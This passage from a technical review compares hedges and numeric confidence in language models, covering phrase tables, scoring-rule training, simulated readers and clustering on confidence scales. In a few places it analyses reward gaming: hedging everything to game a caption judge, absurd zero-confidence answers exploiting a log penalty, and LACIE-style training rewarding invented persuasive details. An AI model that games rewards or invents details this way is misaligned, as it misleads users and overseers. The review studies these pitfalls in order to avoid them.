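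Putting the hedge first could also lead a model to a worse answer. Suppose OLMo names one director in four of its ten samples and a different director in each of the other six. The most common answer gets "somewhat doubtful", because three of the other nine samples agree with it. Each of the other six answers gets "impossible". A model that writes the most probable hedge first will choose "impossible" and then name one of those six directors. A model that answers first will name the most common director and then add "It is somewhat doubtful."

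This would explain why "impossible" was more frequent with woven-in hedges (33.9%) than with appended ones (27.5%), and it would support Chaudhry and colleagues' explanation that an early hedge affects the answer. But the accuracy results support that explanation only weakly. The woven-in version was right less often than the appended one on PopQA (21.9% against 23.1%) and slightly more often on the other two sets, so any effect is small.

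The case for putting the hedge after the answer is stronger. Chaudhry and colleagues used a model to extract the hedges and gave it a list of every valid phrase. In their manual checks, it was right more than 95% of the time. They did not report a separate check for each placement, but a misreading as large as the one in the OLMo study is unlikely.

Models that reason before answering can also express doubt during their reasoning. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained one version of a model to state a numeric confidence after its answer and another to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. In the first version, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. The second version, combined with a small detector that read the model's internal vectors, flagged 88.2% of wrong answers for a document search, up from 15.1% before training.

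These two results measure different things, so they don't show which placement is better. A confidence score at the end helps a user decide whether to trust the answer, while a marker in the middle lets a system look something up before the model finishes answering. Guo and colleagues see the two as complementary.

### Scoring hedges with the table that produced them

To calculate calibration, Chaudhry and colleagues converted each hedge back into a number with the same table they had used to write the training data. A label of 0.8, for example, becomes "likely" in the training data, and when the model writes "likely", the table converts it back to about 0.8. The score measures whether the model picked the right level, but not whether the word suits that level.

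ECE and Brier score use the number the table assigns to each phrase, whatever readers take the phrase to mean. If the table had used "unlikely" for 0.8 and "likely" for 0.3, a model that learned it perfectly would get the same scores but mislead its readers. The names "john" and "sam" worked as confidence labels for GPT-3 for the same reason. Chaudhry and colleagues took their ranges from the University of Illinois survey, so their table is a reasonable guess at what readers understand, but their evaluation doesn't test that guess.

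The two tables in fact disagree about common words:

| Hedge | Chaudhry and colleagues | Eikema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1.00 | 0.90–1 |
| Likely | 0.75–0.86 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Unlikely | 0.18–0.39 | 0.20–0.30 |
| Impossible | 0–0.01 | 0–0.10 |

The ranges for "likely" don't overlap. Each model could get an excellent score with its own table, yet a user who switched from one to the other would see the same word used for quite different odds. The median reader in Kucharski's quiz put "likely" at 75%, which is at the edge of the first range and above the second. The evaluation would count an OLMo answer with a consistency of 0.62 as almost perfectly hedged, but a typical reader would take it to be 13 points more certain.

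Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the answers instead of using a lookup, but they gave it examples that follow their own table, which limits the test's independence. The examples rate "unlikely" at 0.3, "somewhat doubtful" at 0.4 and "almost impossible" at 0.2, each the top of the hedge's range. The human check had the same limitation, because the researchers also used Vogel and colleagues' averages when they rated the answers. GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with theirs.

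Eikema and colleagues also trained OLMo with a different set of hedges, from "highly improbable" through "maybe" and "good chance" to "definite". Faithfulness was about the same with the new set (0.80), the original set (0.78) and a random mix of the two (0.80). They concluded that the method is robust to the choice of hedges. This is true of the training, but they also replaced the hedges in the judge's examples, so the result doesn't show that readers would understand both sets equally well.

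Instead of using a shared table, a developer could measure what each hedge means when a particular model uses it. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* did this for 13 models without special training, defining a hedge's meaning as the model's average consistency when it used that hedge. For Llama 3.1 8B, these averages missed the consistency of new answers by 0.16 on the same kind of question and by 0.29 on other kinds. Models without special training therefore don't have their own stable meanings for hedges that a better table could record. Fine-tuning can teach them stable meanings, but users still have to understand what each hedge means.

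That requires ratings from people who haven't seen the table. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) criticizes an earlier scoring method because its developers had checked it on only 18 phrases, and offers a large set of human-rated hedged statements instead. Human raters also preferred Liu and colleagues' rewritten hedges to those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons on diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit. But these raters compared the wording and did not estimate the probability that an answer was right.

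### When the model calls its own answer impossible

About a third of OLMo's woven-in answers used "impossible", and another fifth used "almost impossible". One sampled answer in the paper reads "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Someone who asked who directed the film would reasonably conclude that the model has information ruling out Michell.

The training data labels an answer "impossible" when none of nine other samples gave the same answer, which can easily happen by chance. An answer that the model gives 10% of the time has a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of getting this label, and one that it gives 20% of the time has a 13% chance. The answer may still be right, in which case the user reads that a correct answer is impossible.

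The low confidence was appropriate. This version of OLMo was right on only 21.9% of the PopQA questions, and its average stated confidence was close to that, at about 29% if we take the middle of each hedge's range. But "impossible" expresses confidence that the answer is wrong, while the model merely lacks confidence that it is right. A number avoids this problem, because "Roger Michell (5%)" still reads as a very weak guess.

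Eikema and colleagues found that language models checking for contradictions could mistake hedges like "almost impossible" for denials. They therefore told the judge, GPT-5, to remove the hedge before comparing answers and not to turn "highly improbable that A" into "not A". Users read hedged answers without these instructions, so they may make the same mistake.

Chaudhry and colleagues' table has the same problem, but much less often, because it uses "impossible" only for confidence of 1% or less. But in one of the examples they used to show a model how to insert hedges, the answer to a question about the capital of India is "It is impossible that it is Delhi."

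A developer can fix this by changing the words at the bottom of the table. "I don't know, but my best guess is Roger Michell" conveys very low confidence without denying the answer. OLMo learned the second set of hedges as well as the first, so there is little reason to expect this change to make training harder.

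## Training with a scoring rule or a simulated reader

Gemini and OLMo learned to hedge by copying confidence labels that researchers had worked out in advance. A model can also learn from whether its answers are correct. It states its confidence, a program checks the answer, and a scoring rule computes a penalty or reward from the stated confidence and the result. The Brier score is one such rule, and it is "proper", meaning that a model with a 70% chance of being right gets its best expected score by stating 70%.

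A scoring rule needs a number. A developer can score a percentage directly but must first use a phrase table or a reader to convert a hedge into a number. The format therefore affects which training methods a developer can use and how much work they take.

### A Brier score for number tokens

The loss in ordinary fine-tuning doesn't depend on how far a wrong number is from the label. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this loss with one that takes the distance into account, and uses no confidence labels.

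The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". At that point it has a probability for every token it might write next. Li and colleagues keep only the tokens for the permitted numbers, 0 to $N$, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. With $q_i$ for the probability of the number $i$, and $y$ for the outcome (1 or 0), the loss is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

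For percentages, $N$ is 100. The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its number at random from those probabilities. A right answer pushes the model's number towards 100, and a wrong one pushes it towards 0. If the model can't distinguish the questions it will get right from similar ones it will get wrong, its number ends up somewhere in between.

To find out where, suppose that the answer has probability $\eta$ of being right. The expected loss is then

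$$\eta(1-\eta) + \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(\frac{i}{N} - \eta\right)^2$$

The model's choice of number doesn't affect the first term. The second is a weighted average of squared distances from $\eta$, so the loss is lowest when all the weight is on the number nearest $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 0.7, putting all the weight on "70" gives a loss of 0.21, compared with 0.2101 for "69" and 0.57 for "10".

The loss also discourages the model from spreading its probability across different numbers. If the model says "50" half the time and "90" half the time, its average answer is 70, but its expected loss is 0.25, which is higher than if it always said "70". This penalty is appropriate when the user sees only one number.

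Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, with one sampled answer per question. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. The table gives averages over HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 |

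The proof describes the minimum of the loss, and training doesn't always reach it. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42 after training. It got 29% of those questions right, so stating 29% every time would have brought its ECE close to zero.

Li and colleagues also asked the trained Llama to state its confidence before answering, which raised its average ECE from 0.108 to 0.177. This fits the Gemini result, where hedges placed after the answer were the best calibrated. However, the comparison favors answering first, because Llama was trained in that order.

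### Training on percentages also improved the hedges

Li and colleagues prompted the same Llama model, which had never trained on hedges, to express its uncertainty in its own words. It wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o converted the wording into a percentage.

| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original, percentages | 0.277 | 0.592 |
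| Original, hedges | 0.191 | 0.624 |
| Trained on percentages, percentages | 0.108 | 0.674 |
| Trained on percentages, hedges | 0.148 | 0.682 |

Training on percentages improved the hedges on both measures, and the trained model's hedges separated right from wrong answers about as well as its percentages did. Much of the gain must therefore come from a better estimate, or better access to one, that the model can express in either format. The percentages had lower ECE after training, but the loss trained them directly, and the hedges' score also depends on how GPT-4o interprets them.

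The improvement also carried over to the labels "high", "medium" and "low". Llama's average AUROC with these labels was 0.651 after training on percentages, up from 0.572. This was slightly lower than its score with percentages, which Li and colleagues attribute to the labels' coarser scale.

### Rewards for stated percentages

Reinforcement learning needs only the finished text. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Models that reason before answering usually get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew.

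Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). If the model states confidence $q$ and the outcome is $y$, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

A confident right answer earns 1, a confident wrong answer loses 1, and a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

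$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Stating $q = p$ removes the second term and leaves $p^2$, which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The penalty therefore gives the model no reason to choose a worse answer.

With a Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding the reward for right answers prevents this, but only because the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A logarithmic penalty has no such limit. If it replaces the Brier penalty, a calibrated answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while an absurd answer with 0% confidence gets 0. By this calculation, the absurd answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best real answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

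Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions that came with paragraphs to read. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
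| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) equaled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. The Brier penalty corrected this with almost no loss of accuracy, although an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high.

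RLCR also prompted the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the gain came from the reward. Damani and colleagues tested the reasoning and the reward separately. On HotpotQA, adding the reasoning to the ordinary model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR model raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, did use the logarithmic score. The model states a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10 to get $\hat{p}$. The reward is

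$$R = \begin{cases}\log \hat{p} & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \log(1-\hat{p}) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

They avoid the loophole by having the model answer first and training only the confidence it states afterward, so the model can't gain reward by answering badly. They limit $\hat{p}$ to between 0.001 and 0.999 because the logarithm of 0 is undefined.

On TriviaQA, the ECE of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A separate classifier that read the model's internal vectors had a similar ECE (0.019) but a lower AUROC (0.817). On medical exam questions, which were not part of the training, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), though AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639.

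The choice of rule also affects which level a model should give on a coarse scale. Under the Brier score, the best level is the nearest one, so a model should switch from 9 to 10 when its chance of being right passes 95%. Under the logarithmic reward with these limits, it should switch at about 98%, because the penalty for a wrong answer is three times as large at 10 as at 9. Users would therefore see "10" less often under the logarithmic reward, even if the model's estimates were the same.

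Percentages are useful for more than computing the reward. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's stated confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. It was close to 100% on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar questions it was over 100%, but by less than for the model trained with the ordinary reward. They also got more accurate final answers by weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated confidence. If the model used hedges instead, either calculation would require a table that converts each phrase to a number.

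### Hedges with fixed values are a coarse numeric scale

These results might suggest that only percentages can benefit from a scoring rule. That is wrong if each hedge has a fixed value. Let $m_k$ be the value of hedge $k$ in a phrase table and $q_k$ the model's probability of choosing it. The loss from ConfTuner becomes

$$\ell = \sum_k q_k (y - m_k)^2$$

and its expected value is $\eta(1-\eta) + \sum_k q_k(m_k-\eta)^2$. The proof still works, because it doesn't require evenly spaced values. The loss is lowest when the model puts all its weight on the hedge whose value is nearest its chance of being right.

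With the medians from Kucharski's quiz, for example, "about even" stands for 50%, "likely" for 75% and "highly likely" for 90%. A model trained with these three hedges should use "likely" when its chance of being right is between 62.5% and 82.5%. The hedges then work as a numeric scale with a few uneven steps, and lose as much precision as any other scale with those steps.

ConfTuner's loss needs one token for each confidence level, but "highly likely" takes more than one. A developer could multiply the probabilities of the successive tokens or use a single placeholder token for the phrase. Percentages have the same problem in models that write each digit as a separate token. Reinforcement learning avoids it, since a program can look up the value of the finished phrase and use it in the RLCR reward. Wang and colleagues did almost exactly this with "low", "medium" and "high" in their 2026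 comparison.

When a fixed table gives two phrases the same value, such as "there is some chance" and "it is doubtful", training with the scoring rule can't teach a model to choose between them. The score also depends only on the hedge, so "It is possible, as every historian agrees, that the canal opened in 1869" would score the same as "It is possible that the canal opened in 1869", although the first sounds much surer.

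A table that records how much readers disagree would improve the reward. Suppose that readers' values for a hedge have mean $\mu_k$ and variance $v_k$. The average Brier penalty over those readers is

$$(y-\mu_k)^2 + v_k$$

Training with this penalty would teach a model to write "better than even" instead of "realistic possibility". People who took Kucharski's quiz gave the two phrases similar probabilities on average, but their answers varied much more for "realistic possibility". Yeh and colleagues have a table of this kind but don't use it as a reward.

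### Paragraphs scored by a simulated reader

A reader model can score a whole passage, including wording that no table lists. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B in two stages to write paragraphs from which a reader could make calibrated forecasts. They first used Anthropic's Claude 2 to turn trivia questions into requests such as "Write a paragraph about the type of creature that a tanager is."

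In the first stage, Llama wrote eight paragraphs for each request. Claude summarized them in one paragraph, stating confidence in each claim according to how many of the eight made it. For example, if most of them called the tanager a bird, Claude would state that with high confidence. Band and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 10,000 of these summaries, which taught it to express doubt within a paragraph.

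The second stage used reinforcement learning. A simulated reader received the paragraph and the original trivia question, listed the answers that the paragraph suggested, and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer $y$, minus a penalty if the probabilities didn't add up to 1:

$$R = \log f(y) - \lambda\,\Bigl|1 - \sum_{y'} f(y')\Bigr|$$

Here $f(y')$ is the reader's probability for answer $y'$, and $\lambda$ was 5. Calling Claude for every paragraph would have been expensive, so Band and colleagues trained two smaller models to imitate it, one to list the answers and one to assign the probabilities.

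In one paragraph, the trained model considered which classic book has a boy hiding in a barrel of apples. It gave *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. *Treasure Island* is right, so the reward would be log 0.75, or −0.29, if the reader accepted these numbers. If *Tom Sawyer* had been the answer, the reward would have been −3.0. For an answer that the paragraph didn't mention, it would have been −9.2, the lowest value that Band and colleagues allowed. The reward therefore encourages the model to name plausible alternatives. Adding an absurd answer with 0% confidence wouldn't raise the reward, because the reader would still have no probability to give the true answer.

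The output mixed numbers and hedges. A biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne included "I estimate with 75% confidence", "I am uncertain whether" and "I am certain that". The summaries in the first stage had both formats, and Band and colleagues left the model free to choose between them. They note that the confidence statements about the main question were usually numbers. The experiment shows that a reader model can be used to train a model to state confidence within prose, but it gives only weak evidence about hedges.

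Band and colleagues tested the models with both Claude and people as readers. The baseline was a version of Llama trained by reinforcement learning to be accurate, without confidence statements.

| Version | ECE, simulated reader | ECE, people | Accuracy, simulated reader | Accuracy, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 0.367 | 0.404 | 63.3% | 59.6% |
| After the first stage | 0.166 | 0.163 | 61.0% | 57.4% |
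| After both stages | 0.108 | 0.116 | 64.7% | 60.1% |

The comparison with the baseline exaggerates the benefit. Readers took the baseline's unhedged paragraphs as certain, so its ECE equaled its error rate. Telling readers that every answer was 63% likely to be right would have removed nearly all of that ECE. But the fully trained model used a wide range of confidence levels, and its answers were right about as often as each level implied. The comparison between the two training stages is more useful, and it shows that scoring the reader's forecasts cut ECE by about a third.

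The improvement partly carried over to other material. On biomedical questions, ECE fell from 0.389 after the first stage to 0.342 after both. In biographies, where Claude judged every claim separately, it fell from 0.301 to 0.266. As the reader model, Claude interpreted the hedges in those biographies using a table of ten phrases with fixed values, such as 0.75 for "likely" and 0.3 for "possible", which it extended to other phrases.

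The human test covered 1,008 questions, each with one paragraph from each of the three versions. The annotators had to ignore what they already knew and interpret the text literally. Band and colleagues screened 117 people, hired the 15 who did best on a test with unambiguous examples, and later dropped five whose judgments agreed poorly with Claude's. Dropping them probably removed some careless work, but it also meant the human test wasn't fully independent of the simulated reader.

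Even after this selection, people and Claude often read the paragraphs differently. For the fully trained model, their confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.63. Two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.89, though Band and colleagues measured this on only 5% of the samples. Average calibration was nearly the same for both kinds of reader, so the differences mostly canceled out across many questions, but that doesn't help a person reading a single paragraph.

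### A listener that accepts or rejects

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also trained models on how a listener judges their answers. One model, the speaker, wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A program removed the answer itself from each response, so that a second model, the listener, had to rely on the speaker's phrasing. The listener then estimated the probability that it would accept the answer.

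Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted an answer as accepted if this probability was above 0.66, the median. They then ranked the four possible results:

| Result | Rank |
|---|---|
| Right and accepted, or wrong and rejected | best |
| Right but rejected | middle |
| Wrong but accepted | worst |

The training data consisted of about 14,000 pairs, each containing two answers to the same question with different ranks. The training method, direct preference optimization, makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

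Once the listener's estimate becomes a yes or no, an answer that sounds 70% sure counts the same as one that sounds 99% sure, so this is not a scoring rule for probabilities. The ranking can teach a model to sound more confident when it is right, but it doesn't teach the difference between "likely" and "almost certain".

Across three models, training raised AUROC by an average of 20.7 percentage points and lowered calibration error by 7.8 points, as judged by the simulated listener. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then asked people to accept or reject answers to 100 trivia questions. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model, without rejecting significantly more right ones. This is better evidence that the wording helped people decide than a calibration score would be.

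The trained models hedged more when they were unsure, and they said "I don't know" more often when they were likely to be wrong. Some of the 47% may therefore come from refusals. When Li and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 74% to 54%, perhaps partly because it refused more often. Qwen's accuracy barely changed.

The models also learned to sound authoritative and add details when they were right. A phrase table can't capture such cues, but training on them can reward invented details. Before training, the speaker sometimes made up a backstory, such as having seen a film in the theater. Only the final answer is checked for accuracy, so an invented detail that persuades the listener improves the response's ranking whenever that answer is right.

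Bani-Harouni and colleagues list LACIE's ECE on TriviaQA as 0.12 and its AUROC as 0.72, compared with 0.02 and 0.86 for their own method. These scores don't show that percentages beat hedges, because LACIE's are based on a listener's reaction to prose and theirs on a number that the model wrote. The models and training signals were different too.

### Rewards and penalties for hedges in 2026

More recent work has mostly applied the reward to numbers rather than hedges. Liu and colleagues trained their sentence-by-sentence confidence scores with reinforcement learning, rewarding faithfulness, accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. They left the conversion into hedges out of this training so that a developer can change the style for different users without repeating it, and because reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat the same few phrases, which the faithfulness score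 doesn't penalize.

They also had the model predict how faithful its own scores were. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the measured share of sentences with a faithful score, the accuracy of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Among responses with above-average faithfulness, training gave more weight to those with a high $Z$. This weighting improved the results by up to 63% over the same training without it.

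Another reason to choose reinforcement learning, according to Liu and colleagues, is that it can account for the order of confidence values, such as 0.9 being higher than 0.7. That is an advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, but ConfTuner's loss also accounts for this order without reinforcement learning.

A reward can also act on hedges directly by penalizing them. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains models to caption images, with a judge comparing the claims in each caption. A model could game such a judge by hedging everything. The system therefore counts phrases such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be", and reduces the reward $R$ when there are too many:

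$$R \leftarrow R\cdot e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\ n - n_{\text{free}})}$$

Here $n$ is the number of hedges and $n_{\text{free}}$ is a quota of one to three for a typical caption of 150 to 300 words. One hedge over the quota lowers the reward by about 10%, and five lower it by about 39%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the doubt was justified, so six hedges about a blurry photograph lower the reward as much as six needless ones. A Brier penalty on each claim would discourage needless hedging without a quota, because it lowers the reward when the model expresses doubt about a claim that turns out to be right.

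## How finely models use a numeric confidence scale

Whole percentages are easy to score and offer 101 levels, while a phrase table usually has about ten. The extra levels are useful only if models use them. Dai and Wang (2026) tested whether six models do, using prompting without fine-tuning, in *Beyond 0–100*, a revised version of the March 2026 paper *Rescaling confidence*. Each model answered 3,136 questions from MMLU, GSM8K (school math problems) and TruthfulQA. After each answer, it gave a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

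### A few round numbers

| Model | Most common number | Share of answers | Right when giving it | Share of the three most common | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% | 21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% | 17 |
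| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% | 15 |

High accuracy doesn't explain these clusters, although a model that gets most questions right should often state high confidence. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 for more than two-thirds of its answers, and about a fifth of those answers were wrong. Merdjanovska and colleagues found similar clusters with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose five most common percentages covered 96% of its answers on classification tasks. Letting the model reason first reduced that share only to 90%.

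### What clustering does to the scores

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two confidence levels. It assigns 100% confidence to 40 answers, of which 37 are right, and 85% to the other 60, of which 54 are right. The 91 right and 9 wrong answers form 819 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 222 pairs and lower confidence in 162, and the other 435 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (222 + 217.5)/819, or 0.54. If the model had used finer numbers that ranked every tied pair correctly, the AUROC would have been 0.80.

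The ECE of the same answers depends on the bins. With ten bins of equal width, eight are empty. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the bin that contains 85% and 0.075 in the bin that contains 100%, so the ECE is 0.06. With five bins, 85% and 100% both fall into the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 91%, so the ECE is 0.

In an extreme case from *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), Gemma 3 1B gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. Its AUROC was 0.498, no better than chance.

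Ties also set a limit that casts doubt on some of Dai and Wang's figures. Let $H$ be the share of right answers that get the top number and $F$ the share of wrong answers that do. No right answer can outrank a wrong one that already has the top number, so

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-F) + \frac{HF}{2}$$

Gemini was right on 78% of all questions and on 79% of those where its stated confidence was 100. This makes $H$ about 0.69 and $F$ about 0.65, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.57. Calculating the limit separately for each set of questions gives limits between 0.58 and 0.64. Dai and Wang report 0.79, so at least one of these figures must be wrong, and their figures for Qwen3-30B conflict in the same way. Other studies confirm the clustering, but small differences between scales in this paper warrant caution.

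Clustering can even change how methods rank. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five ways of estimating confidence. For each, they plotted the accuracy of the remaining answers as a developer rejects the least confident ones. When they joined the available cut-offs with straight lines, sampling four answers and counting how many agreed ranked first, with an area under the curve of 0.808. When they held accuracy constant between cut-offs, the same method ranked last, with 0.683. The curve ends at 100% accuracy by convention, so a straight line from the last real cut-off rises towards 100% even though the remaining answers are all tied in confidence.

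### Shorter scales

Dai and Wang repeated their test with scales from 0 to 5, 10, 20 and 50. Their main measure, meta-d′, comes from psychology, where researchers use it to study how well people know when they are right. It splits the answers into high and low confidence at a cut-off. With $H$ and $F$ now the shares of right and wrong answers above the cut-off,

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

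where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1. If the two shares are equal it is 0, however confident the model sounds overall.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ adjusts for the difficulty of the task. In human experiments, d′ measures how well a person performs the task, such as telling whether a light flashed. A ratio of 1 means the person's confidence reflects all the information behind the choice, and a lower ratio means some of it is lost. Dai and Wang calculated both quantities from the model's stated confidence, at different cut-offs, so their ratio is a weaker check than the one psychologists use.

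The table averages the ratio over seven models because Dai and Wang added Llama 3 8B to this comparison. The ECE averages cover the original six.

| Scale | Ratio of meta-d′ to d′ | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 50 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

Every model had its highest ratio on the scale from 0 to 20 and its lowest on the scale from 0 to 5. Ratios on the scale from 0 to 100 were lower than on the scale from 0 to 20 by 0.03 for GPT-5.2 and by up to 0.08 for the other models. This gap stayed the same when Dai and Wang sampled answers from two of the models with more randomness.

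The shorter scale, from 0 to 20, seems to have broken up some of the clusters. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's confidence ratings on the scale from 0 to 100 were about as varied as if it had used 2.8 numbers equally often, compared with 7.2 numbers on the shorter scale.

The cut-offs may exaggerate how badly the shortest scales did. Dai and Wang converted all confidence to a scale from 0 to 1 and counted it as high if it was above 0.9 or, in a second version, above 0.95. A model that is 95% sure can write 95 on the 0 to 100 scale or 19 on the 0 to 20 scale, and either passes the lower cut-off. On the 0 to 10 scale it has to choose between 10, which passes, and 9, which converts to exactly 0.9 and fails. The cut-offs can't explain why the 0 to 20 scale did better than the 0 to 100 scale, since 19 and 95 convert to the same value.

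The improvement in ECE is less convincing because it depends on how the answers are binned. Switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale lowered GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers. The same change in binning shrank Llama 4 Maverick's improvement from 0.033 to 0.003.

The evidence suggests that prompted models gain little from having 101 confidence levels instead of about ten. Merdjanovska and colleagues also tried a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3-32B's five most common numbers then covered 99% of its answers, up from 92% with percentages, but the area under the stepwise curve barely changed (0.716 against 0.713).

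### Scales with unfamiliar endpoints

Dai and Wang found that models did worse on confidence scales with unusual endpoints, which would not happen if they simply placed their estimates on whatever scale the prompt described. On a scale from 0 to 73, only 15 of the 74 numbers are multiples of five, but they made up between 71% and 83% of each model's answers. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was 0.06 to 0.09 lower than on the scale from 0 to 100. Even a scale from 0 to 97 lowered it by 0.02 for every model.

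The models had more trouble with a scale from 3 to 38, where between 9% and 21% of each model's answers were well outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the models' answers still clustered near the top, and GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69. These results suggest that the models often write a familiar number instead of working out where their confidence belongs on the scale. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers occur in training text, which is plausible, though they did not measure it.

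### Numbers and labels in machine translation

Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, found that models used numbers even more coarsely when they judged translations. Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B translated English into five languages and then rated their confidence in each word, without being told whose translation it was. The models gave their ratings either as a number from 0 to 1 or as one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain".

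Every number was a multiple of 0.1, so the numeric format had at most 11 levels, compared with six for the verbal format. For Aya 23, 97% of the word ratings were also multiples of 0.2, of which there are only six, the same as the number of verbal labels. For Llama, the share was 49%.

Marashian and colleagues gave the labels evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The labels had much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the numeric format, at 0.12 against 0.26 for Aya 23 and 0.09 against 0.24 for Llama. Judging by the score of a random baseline, human annotators marked errors in only about one token in twenty, so nearly all of the numeric format's ECE came from confidence that was too low. A format can lower its ECE on such data just by giving higher values on average.

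Neither format was clearly better at finding the errors. Marashian and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that were wrong with the share of wrong tokens that were flagged. F1 was 0.13 for numbers and 0.10 for labels with Aya 23, and 0.16 for numbers and 0.17 for labels with Llama.

### How training labels create clusters

Fine-tuning can make a model's stated confidence cluster less on a few numbers or shift the clusters to new numbers, depending on the confidence labels. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The number of correct answers determined each question's label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

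Cacioli first kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training on wrong answers. This removed nearly all the low confidence labels. The trained model stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

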